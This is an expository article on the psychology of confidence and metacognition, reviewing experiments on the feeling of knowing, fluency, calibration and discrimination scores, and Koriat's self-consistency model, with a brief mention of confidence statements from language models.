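# Whether introspective feelings of confidence are evidence of internal states

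## What a feeling of confidence could be evidence of

People feel more or less sure of what they remember, what they know and why they acted as they did. Psychologists call this feeling confidence and study it as part of metacognition, the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. Confidence can lead a witness to testify or a student to stop revising. Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, also generate statements of confidence in their answers. Listeners tend to treat such confidence as a sign of something inside the speaker, such as a memory or a motive, but whether they are right depends on what produces it.

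A woman on her way to work is sure that she locked her front door. Her confidence might indicate that she did lock it. It might indicate that she has a memory trace of locking it, meaning a stored record of the event, whether or not she can retrieve it at a given moment. Or it might indicate only that an answer came easily when she asked herself the question, and she stopped searching. Psychologists call this ease or speed of thought fluency.

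On most mornings truth, trace and ease occur together, so people rarely distinguish them. But suppose she locked the door while talking on the phone and kept no memory of it. Her mental picture of locking it comes from other mornings, so her answer is true but isn't based on a trace from this morning. Or suppose she turned the key and remembers turning it, but the bolt missed the frame. In that case the trace is genuine, but her answer is false because the door is not locked.

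Ease can also occur without either of the others. Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, had people listen to simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick", some of which they also carried out or imagined carrying out. In a later session, they imagined various actions one, three or five times. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to falsely remember performing it in the first session. This happened even with actions that the first session had never mentioned. In the campus experiment in *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine*, imagining an action once was enough to produce false recollections two weeks later, whether the action was bizarre or familiar.

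Watching someone else do something can also lead people to misremember doing it themselves. Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024), in *Observation inflation as source confusion*, mention locking the door and taking medication as cases where such errors have serious consequences. In their online experiments, people took another agent's actions for their own about as often as they made the reverse mistake, which suggests confusion between similar memories more than a tendency to claim credit. These experiments mostly asked people what they had done, not how sure they were, but in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, imagining an event made participants surer that it had happened in their own lives.

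Confidence can also fall while memory stays accurate. *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (2003) describes an experiment in which healthy volunteers repeatedly checked an animated gas stove while a control group checked light bulbs. Afterwards, the stove checkers remembered the state of the stove as accurately as the control group did, but their memories were much less vivid and detailed, and they trusted them less. Later experiments have also found some loss of accuracy, but it was far smaller than the loss of confidence.

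### Introspection, self-report and subjective confidence

A self-report is a statement that a person or a model makes about its own states, however it arrived at the statement. "I remember locking the door" is a self-report, while "I locked the door" is a claim about the world. Introspection, a narrower term, means forming a judgement about one's own current or very recent mental states by a route that depends on those states. No simple account of introspection is widely accepted, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Introspection* (2010) contrasts two ways a person can learn about her own mind. She can learn about it as she learns about other people's minds, by reading psychology books, watching her face in a mirror or noting how she has behaved in the past. Most philosophers think she can also learn about it in a way that nobody else can.

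A person can arrive at the same self-report by introspecting or by inferring it from what she knows about herself. If the woman says "I remember locking it" because she knows that she always locks up and always remembers doing so, she is reporting on herself without introspecting, and her husband could have said the same about her on the same grounds.

When a self-report concerns a present mental state, the first two of the three possibilities merge, because "I am angry" is true exactly when the anger exists. Ease remains separate. Someone asked why she snapped at a colleague may immediately and confidently answer "I was tired" because tiredness is the usual explanation for snapping at people. She would have answered just as readily if the real cause had been something else.

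Subjective confidence is the felt or stated degree of certainty that an answer, memory or self-report is right. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, uses "confidence" only for beliefs about the success of one's own mental operations, and "certainty" for beliefs about anything else, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

The confidence people report can differ from the confidence they feel. In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) describe someone who thinks of two plausible answers to a question and has a strong feeling about each. If the experimenter accepts only one, the person may report low confidence in it because they know the other could be correct. The low rating then reflects competition between two answers that both felt right.

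### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens divide thinking into two levels. Remembering, learning and searching happen at the object level, and the meta-level contains a running model of that activity. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops processes at the object level. In the front door example, the feeling of being sure is a product of monitoring, and the decision to walk on or turn back is control.

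This framework also describes how a search of memory ends. When a possible answer comes to mind, the person gives it if her confidence in it passes some threshold. Otherwise, she keeps searching for as long as the effort seems worthwhile. If nothing better turns up, the threshold may drop, and she may give an answer she rejected earlier. At other times, people stop at the first answer that seems good enough. The end of a search therefore depends on patience and on how much a mistake would matter, as well as on what is in memory. When asked for the capital of Australia, some people retrieve Sydney, and nothing in the retrieval itself indicates that the capital is Canberra.

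A person's confidence is good evidence of what they will do next, including what they will tell a court. Koriat and Helstrup (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, review experiments in which participants could withhold answers they doubted. The correlation between a person's confidence in an answer and the decision to give it averaged .95 or more, and people relied heavily on their confidence even when it was barely related to accuracy.

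For this reason Nelson and Narens do not dismiss introspective reports or take them at face value. They compare introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer might assume that the telescope gives a perfect view of the sky, while a specialist in optics tests it to find out what it shows correctly and where it distorts. Researchers who take the specialist's approach to introspection treat a report of confidence as behaviour to explain, and they can score it against the facts.

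### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be scored on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If someone is well calibrated, 75% of the answers they give with 75% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists also call it resolution, relative accuracy or metacognitive sensitivity. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) uses both properties to compare people with language models.

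Suppose Ann and Ben each answer 20 quiz questions and say how sure they are of each answer. Both get 12 right.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The ten answers with higher confidence | 65% sure, 6 correct | 100% sure, 9 correct |
| The ten answers with lower confidence | 55% sure, 6 correct | 80% sure, 3 correct |
| Average confidence | 60% | 90% |
| Share correct | 60% | 60% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.05 | 0.30 |
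| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Gamma correlation | 0 | 0.91 |

Ann is well calibrated. She is right 60% of the time, and her confidence is always within five points of that. But she is right just as often when she is less confident as when she is more confident, so her confidence doesn't help a listener find her eight mistakes. Ben is overconfident by 10 points when he claims to be certain and by 50 points when he says 80%. Yet a listener who kept only the answers Ben was certain of would have nine right answers and one wrong one.

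Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated person would score zero. Ann's gaps are both 5 percentage points, so her error is 0.05. Ben's are 10 and 50 points, so his is 0.30.

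AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Twelve right answers and eight wrong ones make 96 possible pairs. For Ben, the right answer has higher confidence in 63 pairs, the wrong answer does in 3, and 30 are ties, so his AUROC is (63 + 15) / 96, or about 0.81. For Ann, the right answer has higher confidence in 24 pairs, the wrong answer does in 24, and 48 are ties, so her AUROC is 0.5.

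The gamma correlation uses the same pairs but leaves out the ties. It is the number of pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence minus the number in which the wrong answer did, divided by the sum of the two numbers, so it runs from −1 to +1. For Ben this is (63 − 3) / (63 + 3), or 0.91. Nelson and Narens preferred gamma partly because ties are unavoidable in memory experiments, and partly because it requires no assumptions about how the ratings are distributed. But because gamma leaves out ties, Ben's 0.91 looks close to perfect even though his confidence does not separate the right answer from the wrong one in almost a third of the pairs.

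A good score on one property does not guarantee a good score on the other. Nelson and Narens point out that a person can have a perfect gamma of +1.0 and still be overconfident, and that Nelson and colleagues had already found this kind of pattern in earlier work.

Discrimination is a better indicator than calibration of whether confidence carries information. Anyone who knows Ben's record can correct for his overconfidence by treating "certain" as 90% and "80% sure" as 30%. No such correction would help with Ann, because her numbers are unrelated to which of her answers are right. However, Steyvers and Peters warn that AUROC, a discrimination score, can rise simply because someone has become better at the task. Fleming describes a measure designed to allow for this, meta-d′, which estimates how well a person would have to perform the task itself to produce the observed confidence ratings.

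### Why ease is hard to rule out

Even if Ben's confidence discriminates well, he may not be able to look into his memory and see which answers have a strong trace behind them. Koriat's chapter in *The Wiley Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* (edited by Keren and Wu, 2015) describes two possible explanations. On the trace-access view, people detect whether a trace is stored and how strong it is, and their confidence reflects what they detect. On the cue-utilization view, they have no such access and infer how likely they are to be right from cues, such as how quickly the answer came.

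Both views predict that confidence will usually go with correctness, because answers that come quickly are usually right. A high AUROC or gamma is therefore consistent with both. The views make different predictions only when an easy answer is wrong or a hard one is right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Metacognition* gives the example of hurried reasoning, in which people overlook something important to the problem and the fluency of their response creates an illusion that it is correct.

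Koriat and Helstrup argue that people use cues like fluency automatically and without being aware of it, which is why knowing feels like an "immediate, unexplained intuition". If they are right, a person can't tell from the feeling where it came from. The woman on her way to work would feel sure in the same way whether her confidence came from a memory of locking up this morning, from memories of other mornings, or from having imagined it over breakfast.

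Memories of real actions do tend to contain more sensory detail than memories of imagined ones, and people use that difference when they judge where a memory came from. But vividness can mislead. Neszmélyi and Pfister note that watching an action can leave behind colours and sounds like those that come from performing it. Trying harder to remember may not help much either, because the woman will probably picture the door again, and in Goff and Roediger's experiments repeated picturing produced the false memories.

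Researchers have to separate the possibilities by experiment, making an answer come to mind more easily without changing its truth or the underlying trace. If confidence still rises, it depends at least partly on ease. Koriat acknowledges that the materials for such experiments are often contrived, because these variables rarely vary independently in ordinary life. The experiments can show what confidence depends on, but they are a poor guide to how often it misleads people outside the laboratory.

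## The feeling of knowing before an answer comes to mind

Sometimes a person can't recall a name but is sure that she knows it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. She has no answer in mind to judge for plausibility, so the feeling must come from either the memory trace itself or cues that suggest the name is in memory.

### Hart's memory monitor

The psychologist J. T. Hart introduced the standard test of this feeling in 1965. Participants first tried to answer general-knowledge questions. When they failed to recall an answer, they judged whether they would recognise it. They then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) give the example "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?", with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as the options. Recognition is usually a more sensitive test than recall. Two people may both fail to recall "Jupiter",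 but one may still pick it out of a list.

Hart's participants did better on questions when they had felt that they knew the answer. Many later experiments found the same, although the feeling is far from perfectly accurate. Hart concluded that people have an internal monitor that directly detects whether a memory trace is present, even when they can't retrieve it. Such a monitor would save effort, because a person could stop searching for a missing answer and look it up, and could avoid relearning one that was already stored.

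Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares Hart's view to a computer's file directory, which lists the names of files so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. On Hart's view, people consult something like a directory of their memories before they try to retrieve anything. Someone with a strong feeling of knowing has found the entry but can't open the file. The comparison also answers the objection that a monitor would need access to everything in memory, because a directory needs only the names of the files.

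The feeling of knowing predicts recognition, and psychologists often took this as evidence for a monitor, but people can predict their performance without one. Someone who knows that she knows nothing about baseball can correctly predict, from that alone, that she wouldn't recognise the name of the Yankees' second baseman in 1962.

Koriat also argues that researchers had built the trace-access view into their methods. Suppose an experimenter asks for the name of the principality between France and Spain. If the participant answers "Andorra", the experimenter moves on to the next question. If she answers "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks how likely she is to recognise the correct answer, which may reveal to her that she was wrong. The experimenter also assumes that her feeling concerns Andorra, even though she has Liechtenstein in mind.

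### Familiar questions

Lynne Reder proposed in the 1980s that the feeling of knowing comes from the question. If the words in the question seem familiar, a reader quickly feels that they know the answer and starts to search for it. If the words don't seem familiar, the reader may say "I don't know" without searching. On this cue-familiarity account, the feeling can arise before the reader has retrieved anything about the answer.

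Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, studied this feeling using arithmetic. Participants saw some problems repeatedly and had to decide very quickly whether they could retrieve each answer from memory or would have to calculate it. After practising 25 + 39, they were more likely to think they could retrieve the answer to 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, even though they had not seen those problems in the experiment and so could not have learned the answers there. The feeling grew stronger the more often they had seen parts of the problem, whether or not they knew the answer.

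The same thing happens with general knowledge. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reviews earlier experiments in which Reder had people judge how common various words were, then asked them questions containing some of those words. People more often felt they could answer these questions, but they were no better at recalling or recognising the answers.

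If people detected the memory trace itself, strengthening the trace should strengthen the feeling. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested this with pairs of words in which the first was the cue for recalling the second. Showing people the cue beforehand raised their feeling of knowing but did not improve recall. When people generated the second word themselves instead of just reading it, they recalled it better, but their feeling of knowing did not rise. In a third experiment, however, prior exposure to the answers also raised the feeling, so it did not depend on the cue alone.

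### Fragments of an answer

Koriat's own account, the accessibility account, explains the feeling of knowing by what comes to mind once a search has begun. A person uses the results of one search to predict the results of the next, on the principle that "If nothing comes to mind now, nothing will come to mind tomorrow." When she tries to recall a name, she may come up with its first letter, a similar-sounding name, or the place where she met its owner. The more of these fragments come to mind, and the more readily, the stronger her feeling of knowing.

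Koriat notes that earlier researchers had linked the feeling to fragments, but had counted only correct ones. This explains little, because people who respond only to correct fragments must already have some way of knowing which fragments are correct, and that ability is what needs explaining. The accessibility account assumes that people have no direct way of knowing whether a fragment is correct. If a "T" comes to mind, it seems like part of the answer whether it is or not, so wrong fragments should strengthen the feeling too.

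To test this, Koriat gave 30 students strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, to memorise. Each string appeared for one second. The students then spent 18 seconds naming the ink colours of words, which kept them from rehearsing the letters. Next they reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but lost all their points for the string if they reported any wrong letter, which discouraged guessing. Finally, they estimated their chance of recognising the string, then tried to pick it out from eight options.

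The students' estimates rose with the number of letters they reported, from 18% when they reported none to 88% when they reported four. Wrong letters contributed to this rise. In 19 of 20 comparisons between trials with the same number of correct letters, estimates were higher when students reported more wrong letters. The raw averages don't show this because students who report many wrong letters usually report few correct ones. Yet wrong letters tended to go with worse recognition.

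Two students each reported four wrong letters on one trial, and their estimates averaged 90%. Both had reported the complete string from the previous trial, in the right order. They did remember the letters they reported, but from the wrong string.

In another of Koriat's experiments, students learned Hebrew translations for invented words that the experimenter described as Somali. When they couldn't recall a translation, they could say whether it meant something good or bad, or decline to answer. They were right 67% of the time when they answered, so they had retained some of the meaning of words they couldn't recall. Their estimates of their chance of recognising the translation averaged 50% when they had judged its meaning correctly, 47% when they had judged it incorrectly and 35% when they had declined. The estimates depended much more on whether students had an impression of the word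 than on whether that impression was right.

These findings suggest a test of privileged access, meaning information about one's own states that an observer with the same public evidence lacks. Koriat compared each student's feeling with a rule that predicted success whenever the student reported three or more letters. In the four-letter experiment, the rule predicted recognition correctly 72% of the time, compared with 61% for the students' feelings. In a second experiment with five-letter strings, the figures were 66% and 59%. The students seemed to know nothing useful about the missing string beyond what they had reported.

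But an observer could match them only because they had said their letters aloud. In everyday life, a person searching for a name is usually the only one who knows which fragments have come to mind. She can therefore have better evidence than anyone else about whether she will recall the name, even if she has no direct access to the memory trace.

### Ordinary and deceptive questions

Letter strings are unlike most of what people try to remember, and these students rarely recalled more wrong letters than correct ones. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) therefore used general-knowledge questions, including some that tend to bring wrong answers to mind. In the first experiment, 36 psychology students received 95 questions with one-word answers. They wrote down an answer if they had one. Either way, they estimated their chance of picking the correct answer from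 four options, on a scale from 25% (chance) to 100%. Then they took the multiple-choice test.

Koriat gave each question two scores. Its accessibility was the percentage of students who wrote any answer, right or wrong. Its output-bound accuracy was the percentage of those answers that were right. When asked for the first Roman emperor, 14 students gave an answer and none said Augustus, so the question's accessibility was 39% and its output-bound accuracy was zero. When asked for Bob Dylan's original family name, only six students answered, but all six said Zimmerman, so that question's accessibility was 17% and its output-bound accuracy was 100%.

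The distinction matters because a question can be hard without being deceptive. Few students knew Dylan's original name, but those who didn't mostly couldn't think of any answer, which is a good reason to feel that one doesn't know. The question about the emperor brought many answers to mind, but they were all wrong.

The students' estimates averaged 95% when they had written a correct answer, 84% when they had written a wrong one and 59% when they had written nothing. Students who wrote nothing still gave higher estimates for questions that had prompted many answers from others. Koriat also compared two sets of 37 questions. The proportion of written answers that were correct was almost the same in both sets, but one set had prompted more answers. Students who wrote nothing felt surer about that set, though they did not do significantly better on it in the multiple-choice test.

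Koriat then separated the questions by output-bound accuracy, the percentage of the answers given that were right. Across all 95 questions, the gamma correlation between feeling and recognition was .49. For the 52 ordinary questions, with accuracy above 50%, it was .69. For the 37 deceptive questions, with accuracy below 50%, it was −.05, which is not distinguishable from zero. Koriat left out the other six questions, which scored exactly 50%. When students felt surest about deceptive questions, they estimated their chances of recognizing the answer at 94% on average but chose correctly only 30% of the time, barely better than guessing.

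One worry is that the same written answers helped to classify the questions and to produce the correlations. Koriat repeated the analysis using only cases where a student had written nothing, so that other students' answers determined which questions counted as deceptive. The correlations were then .50 for ordinary questions and still −.05 for deceptive ones.

The question "In which U.S. state is Yale University located?" shows how a deceptive question works. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that 15 of the 36 Israeli students (42%) answered it. None of them said Connecticut, and they named nine other states. The students who wrote nothing put their chance of recognising the correct state at 45%, but the success rate was 8%, below the 25% that guessing would produce. Presumably the name "Yale" was familiar and brought various American states to mind, which made them feel close to the answer. On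 the recognition test, the correct state may have looked less plausible than the ones they had been considering.

Another group of students, asked which state is home to the College of William and Mary, gave no answers and had little feeling of knowing. They had the same list of American states to choose from, but the unfamiliar name didn't prompt them to go through it.

### Judgements made within five seconds

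A feeling that arises after a long, failed search could differ from one that arises at the start. In a second experiment, Koriat read questions aloud to 30 new students and gave them five seconds to estimate their chance of choosing the correct answer from two options. The ordinary and deceptive questions had nearly equal accessibility. Questions in a third set rarely brought any answer to mind. The table leaves out the few cases where students thought of an answer in time.

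| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions | Low-accessibility questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 76.1% | 76.4% | 58.7% |
| Correct on the two-option test | 73.3% | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Gamma between estimate and recognition | .31 | −.18 | .02 |

The students felt equally sure about the ordinary and deceptive questions, although they did far better on the ordinary ones. They did about equally badly on the deceptive and low-accessibility questions, but felt much surer about the deceptive ones. Among the deceptive questions, the correlation was now reliably negative, so the surer they felt about a question, the less likely they were to get it right. A monitor that detected the correct answer would not produce this pattern.

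Until then, Koriat had inferred the number of fragments from how often other people answered. A third experiment checked this by giving 18 students 30 seconds per question to write down whatever came to mind, such as letters or the number of syllables. When they failed to find an answer, they produced an average of 0.38 fragments for both ordinary and deceptive questions, compared with 0.17 for low-accessibility questions. They also produced more accurate fragments for ordinary questions than for deceptive ones. The numbers are small, and many fragments may be too vague to write down. Even students who wrote no fragments felt surer about the questions that tended to bring more to mind.

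Accessibility doesn't fully explain the feeling of knowing. Estimates for the low-accessibility questions still varied widely, and Koriat acknowledges that other factors probably contribute. Averages across students also leave out what each person knows about a topic. Someone who has lived in Canberra may have good reason to feel sure about the capital of Australia, even though the question misleads most people.

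### Why the feeling is usually right

Koriat argues that the feeling of knowing is accurate because memory itself is accurate, even though people respond to fragments without knowing whether they are correct. Memory tends to produce correct fragments when people have learned something, and they usually draw a blank when they haven't. Someone who treats "something came to mind" as a sign that she knows will therefore be right most of the time.

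In the letter experiments, 89% of the letters that students reported were correct, so the total number they reported mostly reflected the number of correct ones. Students could therefore make good predictions without distinguishing correct letters from wrong ones.

The general-knowledge experiments show what happens when this condition fails. Among the 37 ordinary questions in Koriat's later experiments, those that prompted more answers also prompted more correct answers (a correlation of .92), while among the deceptive questions, those that prompted more answers prompted more wrong ones (.94). Greater accessibility predicted better recognition in the ordinary set and worse recognition in the deceptive set. The students could have been using the same method for both sets of questions.

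Ease of recall also strengthens the feeling of knowing. In the experiment with five-letter strings, students began their reports sooner when all their letters were correct than when some were wrong. They also felt surer after quick reports than after slow ones, even when the number of letters was the same. The difference in speed may explain why correct letters strengthened the feeling more than wrong letters did. A defender of trace access could say instead that the students sensed which letters were correct. The experiment can't rule that out, because Koriat measured speed without manipulating it. However, speed could explain the result without a monitor.

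People make the judgement before they take the test, so the feeling's accuracy also depends on whether what comes to mind now resembles what will come to mind later. It usually does. Questions that prompted many answers in one of Koriat's experiments tended to prompt many in the others. But a person may become overconfident after a burst of associations that soon runs out, or she may feel that she doesn't know a name and then recall it.

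A feeling of knowing can therefore be good evidence that a person knows the answer, even without access to the memory trace, if the question is of a kind that usually brings correct information to mind. She may be unable to tell whether a question is of this kind, because deceptive questions feel much like ordinary ones.

### Familiarity first, then search

Cue familiarity and accessibility are hard to separate because familiar questions tend to bring more to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that both contribute, in two stages. First, the familiarity of the question produces a quick feeling of knowing. If the question seems familiar enough, the person begins a deliberate search, and the feeling is then adjusted according to how much comes to mind. If the question seems unfamiliar, she hardly searches, so the number of possible answers she could have thought of makes little difference.

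They tested the model with 72 questions, arranged in groups of four. In one group, the questions asked who composed the music for "Swan Lake", who choreographed it, and the same two things about "The Legend of Joseph". "Swan Lake" is the more familiar ballet, and most people can name more composers than choreographers. The researchers had chosen the questions after asking other students how familiar the names seemed and how many members of each category they could list in 40 seconds.

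In an experiment with 40 students, the feeling of knowing was stronger for questions with many possible answers, averaging 45%, than for questions with few, averaging 38%. This happened even though having more possible answers should, if anything, make the right one harder to identify. Familiarity had a larger effect, with averages of 49% for familiar names and 33% for unfamiliar ones. As the model predicted, the number of possible answers mattered mainly when the name was familiar.

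Koriat and Levy-Sadot found the same pattern in eight groups of questions for which no student had recalled a correct answer. They checked these groups because the students had also recalled somewhat more correct answers to the familiar questions with many possible answers, so they could have been detecting real knowledge. Across all the questions, the students scored only 28% on a test with four options, so most of the differences in their feelings had little to do with what they knew.

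The evidence that the stages follow one another in time is weaker. In a further experiment, some students had to decide as soon as they had read each question whether to stake points on getting it right later, while others had to wait ten seconds. According to the model, the number of possible answers should have had little effect on the immediate decisions. But students who decided immediately staked points on 48% of the questions with many possible answers and 35% of those with few. The effect was smaller but still present in another group, who took an average of only 1.7 seconds to decide.

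Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggest that reading a question automatically brings some associations to mind before any deliberate search begins. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it makes the two stages less distinct. Their experiments support the claim that both cues affect the feeling better than the claim that one comes first.

### Words on the tip of the tongue

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, the feeling of knowing is so strong that the missing word seems about to come to mind. Many people feel that they are sensing the word itself, which makes this the most intuitive case for trace access, the view that the feeling comes from detecting the stored memory. Tip-of-the-tongue states happen most often with names. Someone who recalls the first letter of a name can rarely check it against other knowledge, because names have few connections to facts about the people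 who have them. If the letter keeps coming to mind, the person can feel very close to recalling the name.

Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 56 people the definitions of 62 words and found that the definitions differed fairly consistently in how often they caused tip-of-the-tongue states. How strongly a definition made people feel at first that they knew the word was largely independent of how well it led them to the right one. Definitions that repeated information or nearly fitted several other words tended to inflate the feeling. Such definitions bring more to mind without making the right word easier to find.

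Schwartz and Smith (1997) induced tip-of-the-tongue states by teaching people about imaginary animals and later asking for the animals' names. People who had seen pictures of the animals had more of these states, but learning about the animals' diet and size made no difference, so additional information doesn't always strengthen the feeling. Koriat and Levy-Sadot found that accessibility mattered most when the question was familiar, but in Schwartz and Smith's study it mattered only when the cue was unfamiliar. Koriat and Levy-Sadot say the reason for the difference is unclear.

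A person in this state may also be looking for the wrong word. In the third of the 1995 experiments, Koriat asked students whether the option they chose in the final test was the one they had been trying to recall. When they chose the correct answer and said they had been looking for it, 71% of the fragments they had written down were correct, compared with 24% when they chose the correct answer but said they had been looking for something else.

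In 19 cases, students chose a wrong option and said it was the word they had been looking for. Their fragments matched that word better than they matched the correct answer. Although 19 cases are few, they suggest that some mistaken feelings of knowing reflect a stored memory. Someone who has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may have a strong memory of "Sydney". Her feeling that she knows the capital can come from that memory, so she is right that she has an answer stored, even though the answer is wrong.

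### Evidence for partial access to the answer

Some evidence suggests that a word can be active in memory even when a person can't recall it. Yaniv and Meyer (1987) gave people definitions of rare words and asked those who couldn't recall a word how strongly they felt that they knew it. People later did better at telling a real word from non-words if they had felt that they knew it. One explanation is that the failed search had partly activated the word, and that people's feelings reflected this activation.

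Connor, Balota and Neely (1992), in *On the Relation Between Feeling of Knowing and Lexical Decision*, replicated the result and then tested another explanation, familiarity with the topic. Someone who knows a lot about sailing will probably feel that she knows a missing sailing term, and she will also identify sailing terms quickly, whether or not she has just searched for one. In a second experiment, participants judged the words and non-words a week before they saw the definitions. They still did better with the words that they later felt they knew. Topic familiarity can explain this, but activation left over from a failed search can't, because the search had not yet taken place.

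Nelson and colleagues reported in 1986 that a person's own feeling of knowing predicted her later recognition better than a group's average feeling did. She must therefore have some information about herself that the averages don't capture. That information could include a faint signal from the memory trace, but it could equally consist of how familiar the topic is to her and which fragments come to mind.

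## Confidence once an answer has been found

A person who has recalled an answer has more evidence on which to base her confidence than someone still searching for one. She can ask whether the answer makes sense and fits with other things she knows. She also has an impression of how easily it came to mind. This ease, or fluency, makes her more confident in the answer even when it is unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

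### Making an answer come faster

Kelley and Lindsay (1993) separated how easily an answer comes to mind from whether it is correct by showing people possible answers before a general-knowledge test. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* reports that some of these answers were correct, some were wrong but related to the question, and some were wrong and unrelated. On the test, participants gave the answers they had already seen faster and more confidently than other answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

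A defender of trace access could say that seeing an answer beforehand strengthened a memory trace and that people detected its strength. But that trace would be of a word they had read, not of a fact that answers the question.

*Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* cites work by Fiechter and Kornell in which repeating a question raised people's confidence in their answers without improving their recall.

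Confidence also seems to depend on how easily an answer comes compared with the answers before it. Pansky and Goldsmith found this when they gave participants 30 multiple-choice questions, as the Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* explains. An answer that takes three seconds may therefore seem quick after a run of hard questions and slow after a run of easy ones.

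How easily reasons come to mind can even affect confidence more than how many there are. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) describes an experiment in which people listed either one reason or four in support of an answer. Those who listed four were less confident. The later reasons were presumably hard to find, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the answer was weak.

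### Ease from another source

People often notice that something feels easy or familiar without knowing why, and may attribute the feeling to the wrong cause. Psychologists call this misattribution. *Attention, memory and consciousness* recounts an old example from the psychologist Edward Titchener. A man glances across a street before crossing, and then a shop window distracts him. When he crosses, he feels that he has crossed this street before. The familiarity is real, but it comes from his glance a moment earlier.

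Jacoby and Whitehouse (1989) produced a similar mistake in the laboratory. Participants studied a list of words and then judged which words in a test had been on it. Just before each test word appeared, a word flashed on the screen. *Could masked conceptual primes increase recollection?* reports that people who did not notice the flashed word were more likely to say they had studied the test word if the two matched, whether or not they had studied it. Jacoby and Whitehouse proposed that the flash made the test word easier to process, and that people took this ease as a sign of memory.

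The bias reverses when people know about the flashed word. According to *Conceptual fluency increases recollection*, when experimenters showed that word for longer or told participants about it, a match between it and the test word made participants less likely to say they had studied the test word. They seem to have attributed their ease in processing the test word to the flash and then overcorrected.

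Bernstein and Welch, in *Awareness, False Recognition, and the Jacoby-Whitehouse Effect*, replicated both results but disputed the claim that the short flashes worked unconsciously. Their participants could tell far better than chance how the flashed word related to the test word. The illusion may therefore require only that people don't connect the ease of reading the test word with the flash. Gallo, Perlmutter and colleagues (2008), in *Distinctive encoding reduces the Jacoby-Whitehouse illusion*, found a smaller effect when people had studied each word with a picture of the object than when they had heard the word spoken. Perhaps people who expect to remember a picture rely less on how easy a word is to read.

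Discounting can also fail with time. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Brown and colleagues (1989) had participants read non-famous names. Participants did not mistake these names for famous ones in a test straight afterwards, but they did a day later. At first they could recollect where they had seen a name and so discount its familiarity. By the next day, the names still felt familiar, but participants no longer recollected where they had seen them. Bernstein (2005) lists other judgements that fluency affects, including how long a word seemed to stay on the screen, how clear it looked, how much people liked something and whether they thought a statement was true.

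Outside such experiments, quick answers are usually right, even among second-grade children, who are also more confident in their quick answers. But in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) used questions that most people get wrong, and people reached the wrong answers faster than the right ones.

### Agreement among considerations

Koriat's explanation of this reversal began with a 1975 experiment on words that participants had presumably never learned. They matched pairs of opposites from foreign languages, such as "chou" and "mei", with English pairs such as "beautiful" and "ugly". They got 58.1% right, when guessing would have given 50%. More surprisingly, their accuracy rose from 54% for answers they called wild guesses to 66% for those they thought reasonably likely to be right. They could hardly have been detecting memory traces of the translations.

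Koriat suspected that people felt surest of the translation that appealed to most people, which was usually the correct one. In 1976 he gave 100 participants 85 word pairs, including many that people tend to get wrong. On those pairs, participants were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

Koriat's 2012 self-consistency model explains this pattern. When people choose between two answers, they call up a small sample of considerations, which may be facts, associations, images or hunches. The model treats each consideration as one equal vote for either answer. People choose the answer with more votes, and their confidence reflects how much the votes agree. They judge this agreement by how much conflict they felt and how much time and effort the choice took, rather than by going back over the considerations.

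Koriat measures agreement with this formula:

self-consistency = 1 − √(p̂q̂)

Here p̂ is the share of the sample that favours the chosen answer and q̂ is the share that favours the other. The square root is the standard deviation of the votes, so it is larger when the votes are more evenly split. Self-consistency is 0.5 for an even split and 1 when all the votes agree.

Suppose the question is whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and 70% of the considerations that could come to mind favour Sydney, perhaps because it is bigger and more famous. A person who samples seven of them will get one of these splits:

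| Split of the seven votes | Self-consistency | Chance of this split in favour of Sydney | Chance of this split in favour of Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 1.00 | 8.2% | 0.02% |
| 6 to 1 | 0.65 | 24.7% | 0.4% |
| 5 to 2 | 0.55 | 31.8% | 2.5% |
| 4 to 3 | 0.51 | 22.7% | 9.7% |
| Any split | | 87.4% | 12.6% |

About 87% of people would choose Sydney. Many of them would get a vote of 6 to 1 or 7 to 0, and so feel highly confident. Hardly anyone would get such a lopsided vote for Canberra, so those who chose it would nearly always feel torn. The average self-consistency would be 0.61 for those who chose Sydney and 0.52 for those who chose Canberra.

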